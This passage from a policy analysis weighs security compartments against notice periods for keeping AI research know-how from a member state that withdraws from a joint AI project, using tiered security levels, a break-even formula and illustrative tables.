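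With no compartments or other controls, she asks a colleague for the recipe in a chat message. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At the first level, the company has secured its accounts and devices, but anyone who can log in can still open any team's files, so she reads the full recipe in those files.

Compartments begin at the second level, where managers enforce them as a habit. Dr. Chen can no longer open the training team's files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. She gets her answer, but she has to wait for two managers and can't read the analysis behind it.

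At the third level, each compartment has a codeword, a list of people who may enter it and its own non-disclosure agreement. Staff can't use their own devices for research, and they have to lock away their notes when they leave their desks. A researcher in the training compartment who shares work with another compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert if the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

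At the fourth level, two people from the training compartment must approve the request. The summary carries a hidden marker that identifies its recipient, and software applies the same export restrictions to any document Dr. Chen bases on it. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi. The company also restricts foreign travel, reviews publications, and requires people with the most sensitive knowledge to report relationships that could expose them to pressure.

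At the fifth level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the training compartment. She sends her question through administrators who can't see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device under a two-person rule. Nobody works on the insights from home, and some staff may have to live on site.

Dr. Chen receives much the same summary at every level from the second upwards. The measures added after the second level mainly stop intruders and spies from learning more than that summary. But when a member withdraws, its staff leave with what the project allowed them to learn, so in this example the informal rules of the second level provide most of the protection against withdrawal. Formal compartments add some protection, because informal rules fail when a manager shares too much or friends talk over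 lunch. Shielded buildings and separate suppliers do very little to protect against a member that leaves openly.

The fifth level also fits a joint project badly. It limits some insights to people with one country's security clearance and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. Most members would be paying for research they could not see, while the country that grants the clearances could see all of it. In Forethought's draft, that country would presumably be the United States, the member whose defection Forethought worries about most.

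### What researchers lose

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figure for how much each level slows research. They consider the first two levels a minimal burden. The third brings noticeable constraints, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. The fourth and fifth would change how the whole organization operates.

The experts consulted disagreed less than one might expect about measures that hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would reduce productivity. They differed on whether the benefits justify the lost productivity in a particular organization. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership. The group was therefore better qualified to judge what a measure would prevent than how it would affect a research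 team.

Dr. Chen's case is also easy because she knows what to ask and which team can answer. A researcher who has never heard of another team's result can't request a summary of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers are particularly hard to confine to one compartment each because they often need to combine insights from several areas.

Compartments may hinder research more as AI does more of the work. The fourth level rules out coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. A joint project could run its own, but the second level already requires models trained on sensitive insights to stay within the security boundary for those insights. If the project treated each compartment as a separate boundary, an assistant that had learned from the training team's documents could not help Dr. Chen's team. That would be a serious loss in an organization like Anthropic,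 where AI already leads about a quarter of the research and development.

Secrecy might also make it harder to keep good people. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki showing that Google DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who leaves, down from roughly 12. The decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing, and Zeki's researchers think those rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But secrecy by itself evidently doesn't drive researchers away, since Anthropic, which also keeps important research secret, added 22 in 2025 for every one who left and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

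### Short ideas and long code

All else being equal, a short idea is harder to protect than a large engineering system, because one person can memorize it. The Chinchilla rule fits in half a sentence, but nobody could memorize a whole training pipeline. If long code also goes out of date fastest, compartmentalization works best on the knowledge that least needs protection.

Low-level chip code fits this pattern well, because engineers have to rewrite it for each new generation of chips. Exact settings for a training run are also hard to remember and may not suit a larger model. The transformer, by contrast, is easy to describe and is still in use after nine years.

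Other cases don't fit. Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget was as short as the Chinchilla rule but lasted only 26 months. The software that extracts and filters training text is long, but it doesn't depend on a particular chip and leaves little trace in the finished model. In Patel and Han's tests, better data saved more compute than better model recipes. Records of failed experiments are also long, but some of their lessons last for years.

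| Know-how | Can staff carry it in their heads? | What makes it lose its value | Case for compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a particular chip | Only the general approach | The next generation of chips | Weak |
| Settings for a particular training run | A few of them | A change in model size or data | Weak |
| Data-filtering software | The principles, but not the details | Outsiders' own experiments | Strong |
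| Records of failed experiments | The main lessons | Outsiders repeating the failures | Strong |
| A new architecture | Yes | Publication or rediscovery | Depends on how many staff need it |
| The fact that a method works | Yes, in one sentence | A product that reveals it | Strong, but only until launch |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgements. They suggest that a project could share its chip code fairly freely among members and concentrate on protecting its data software and failure records.

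Restricting access to files isn't enough, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same training recipe can exist as code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge. An engineer who wrote a data filter can write another from memory. One of their third-level measures applies to staff who only use a method. The project's software combines the sensitive parts when a job runs and removes access to them afterwards, so these staff can train a model with the method without keeping a copy. Anyone repairing or improving the method still needs to see how it works.

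A new architecture is hard to compartmentalize because the people who write kernels, prepare data and plan training runs all have to adapt their work to it. Including them all in the compartment leaves very little protection, but if they are excluded, the lab loses part of the architecture's benefit.

### A break-even calculation

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether compartments are worth the delay they cause, so this example uses invented values. Suppose compartments slow a project by 5%. Each year it makes only 11.4 months' worth of progress, a loss of 0.6 months. Suppose also that one member has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, that it would have a 12-month head start, and that compartments would halve that head start. The expected reduction is 0.05 × 6 months, or 0.3 months a year.

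Compartments then pay only if the project counts a month denied to the departing member at least twice as heavily as a month of its own progress. If the head start were 4.8 months, the expected denial would be 0.12 months, and a denied month would have to count five times as much. In general:

**break-even weight = 12 × s / (p × d × H)**

Here s is the slowdown, p the yearly chance of withdrawal, d the share of the head start that compartments deny, and H the head start in months. The table keeps s at 5% and d at one half.

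| Head start without compartments | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 34 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 4.8 months | 25 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 months | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 32 months | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The chance of withdrawal matters as much as the head start. At 1%, compartments look hard to justify even under a research ban that makes a threefold advantage last 32 months, but at 20% they can be worthwhile even when knowledge goes out of date quickly. The founders will find this chance very hard to estimate, and it could rise sharply after an election or a dispute over sharing profits.

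Compartments that cut a withdrawing member's advantage from tenfold to threefold deny it about half of its head start. But if the member's AI rediscovers the missing methods after four months, the expected denial at a 5% annual chance of withdrawal is only 0.2 months a year, and the break-even weight is 3.

The calculation may also overstate how much compartments delay progress. They slow the search for better methods, but they needn't slow chip purchases. At historical rates, methods improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, so methods account for ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute. A 5% slowdown in research on methods would therefore set overall progress back by only about 0.24 months a year. The break-even weight would fall from 2 to 0.8 with a 12-month head start, and from 5 to 2 with a 4.8-month one.

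The value of a denied month depends on the project's position. If private companies are close behind, the project could lose its lead by losing 0.6 months every year, and it would be odd to value a month of the member's delay at twice a month of the project's own time. If the project has a legal monopoly, it has room to go more slowly. A weight of 2 or even 5 would then be reasonable where a few months determine whether defences against a dangerous capability are ready in time.

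Counting only one member understates the risk. If each of nine founders independently had a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one would leave that year would be 37%. But most of the nine could not do much with the knowledge because they lack the chips, so a project would do better to calculate p and H for the two or three members that could.

Compartments also guard against theft, which is what RAND's levels are for. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that someone steals enough to gain a 12-month head start, and that compartments would deny half of that head start as well. This adds 0.6 months to the expected denial, for a total of 0.9, and lowers the break-even weight from 2 to about 0.7. With a 4.8-month head start in both cases, the break-even weight falls from 5 to about 1.7.

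Protection against theft could justify compartments that the risk of a member withdrawing would not justify on its own. In that case, the founders should consider only the further restrictions they would add because of that risk, such as keeping a particular member's staff out of a particular compartment. They should compare how much those restrictions would delay the work with how much more know-how they would keep from a member that withdraws.

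### Letting knowledge age before the member leaves

A notice period lets a departing member's know-how age before it leaves. Once the member announces its departure, the project stops showing it new work, and outsiders catch up while it waits. After twelve months' notice, a tenfold advantage has 13 months left at a catch-up rate of 3 and none at a rate of 16.

Unlike compartments, a notice period costs almost nothing until somebody leaves. Suppose a member has 200 engineers in the project, and the project pays each of them $350,000 to stay away from research for a year. That comes to $70 million, or an average of $3.5 million a year if the chance of withdrawal is 5% a year. If compartments slow research by 5% on a project that spends $10 billion a year on it, they waste about $500 million of work a year. These figures are also invented, except for the salary, which is about what Ho estimates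 for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some employers already pay for such a delay. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes restrictions that kept some staff out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Some senior researchers spent the whole year on "garden leave", drawing a salary but unable to work for a competitor. According to Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, the restrictions lasted six months for some of DeepMind's staff in Britain and a year for a smaller number.

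An employer that pays $350,000 to keep a researcher idle for a year presumably thinks the delay is worth at least that much. This is evidence against the claim that AI know-how is worthless within weeks, but it doesn't show how long secrets last, because garden leave also deprives a rival of the researcher's labour and may discourage resignations. Terms also vary, and The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) reports that Edward Hughes had only three months of garden leave when he left DeepMind to co-found a company called Inherent.

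Hedge funds in London impose longer waits, often 18 months to two years for portfolio managers and perhaps one year for an analyst. But non-competes in Britain are usually unpaid, so a long one costs the employer little. The longer waits are therefore only weak evidence that trading secrets last longer than AI secrets. The paid periods at DeepMind are better evidence of what a delay is worth. American practice isn't useful evidence either way, because California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce non-competes, however much an employer would pay for one.

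British employers may soon have less freedom to use non-competes. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised on 9 October 2026 to legislate against those that stop start-ups from hiring, after Inherent co-ordinated a letter from more than 20 start-up founders. The founders also wanted limits on long notice periods and garden leave. According to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026), the government plans further consultation before setting out the details in early 2027. The law currently sets no maximum length for a non-compete, but courts will enforce one only if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest.

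A survey gives some idea of how long a delay employers want. Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) reports that most of the law firm's surveyed clients would rather keep the present law, but would prefer a maximum of 6 or 12 months if the government imposes one. The clients come from many industries, so their answers are weak evidence about AI in particular.

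Employers also seem to treat compartmentalization as a substitute for delaying employees' moves to competitors. In City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up*, the lawyer Andrew Czechowski predicts that limits on non-competes would lead to longer notice periods and more garden leave. He also expects employers to share less confidential information with people they think might leave, which he warns could hurt company performance.

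Waiting works less well against a state than against an employee. A researcher on garden leave can't start the new job, but a government that has given notice can question its own engineers the same day and spend the year building data centres, so it loses no time. It can also prepare before it gives notice, for example by moving its best people into the most valuable teams. Twelve months' notice gives full protection only if the project can stop the member from using what it knows during that time. *Article XV* partly achieves this by making the leaving state give up its large chip clusters before it goes.

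A year's wait also removes some kinds of knowledge more than others. Damien Couture, a trader whose former employer sued him over a non-compete, told The Irish Times that after a certain point people remember only skill and experience, nothing precise enough to be confidential. He considers a wait of up to a year reasonable. The lawsuit gives him an interest in the matter, but a departing member's engineers would probably also forget the exact settings first and keep their general skill.

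### Protecting everything, a few secrets, or none

Waiting works best for secrets that outsiders will soon discover, and compartments work best for secrets that outsiders won't discover for years. A project can combine the two. Take the earlier example of a member with three secrets, each of which halves the compute it needs. Outsiders discover them after 3, 12 and 60 months, so the member gets a total of 75 months of exclusive use. Suppose that compartments work perfectly, that each secret accounts for a third of the 0.6-month yearly slowdown, and that the member can't use its knowledge during a notice period.

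| Policy | Months of exclusive use the member keeps | Yearly slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments, no notice | 75 | None |
| Compartments around all three secrets | 0 | 0.6 months |
| A compartment around the 60-month secret | 15 | 0.2 months |
| Twelve months' notice | 48 | None |
| Notice, and a compartment around the 60-month secret | 0 | 0.2 months |

If the project has a notice period, compartments around the two shorter-lived secrets add 0.4 months to the yearly slowdown and deny the member nothing. Without a notice period, they deny the member another 15 months. So a project has more reason to protect everything if it can't enforce notice or fears a member will leave without warning.

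Splitting the slowdown equally among compartments biases the comparison towards selective protection. If the 60-month secret is an architecture that everyone uses, its compartment might cause most of the slowdown. Protecting a data filter that ten people maintain would slow work far less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tightening compartments around techniques that have unusually long shelf lives or transfer easily to other models. A joint project should also consider how many people need each technique, and probably leave the most widely needed ones uncompartmented.

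The project also has to guess in advance which secrets will last, and it will sometimes be wrong. A secret is more likely to last if the finished product doesn't reveal it, testing it takes a very large training run, and outsiders have no particular reason to try it. OpenAI's reasoning method would have failed the first condition as soon as o1 was released.

Sharing a method too widely is a more serious mistake than restricting it too tightly, because the project can open a compartment later but can't make people forget what they have learned. This is a reason to start a promising new method in a small compartment and review it every few months. Once outsiders have the method, the project can let all its staff use it and recover the lost speed.
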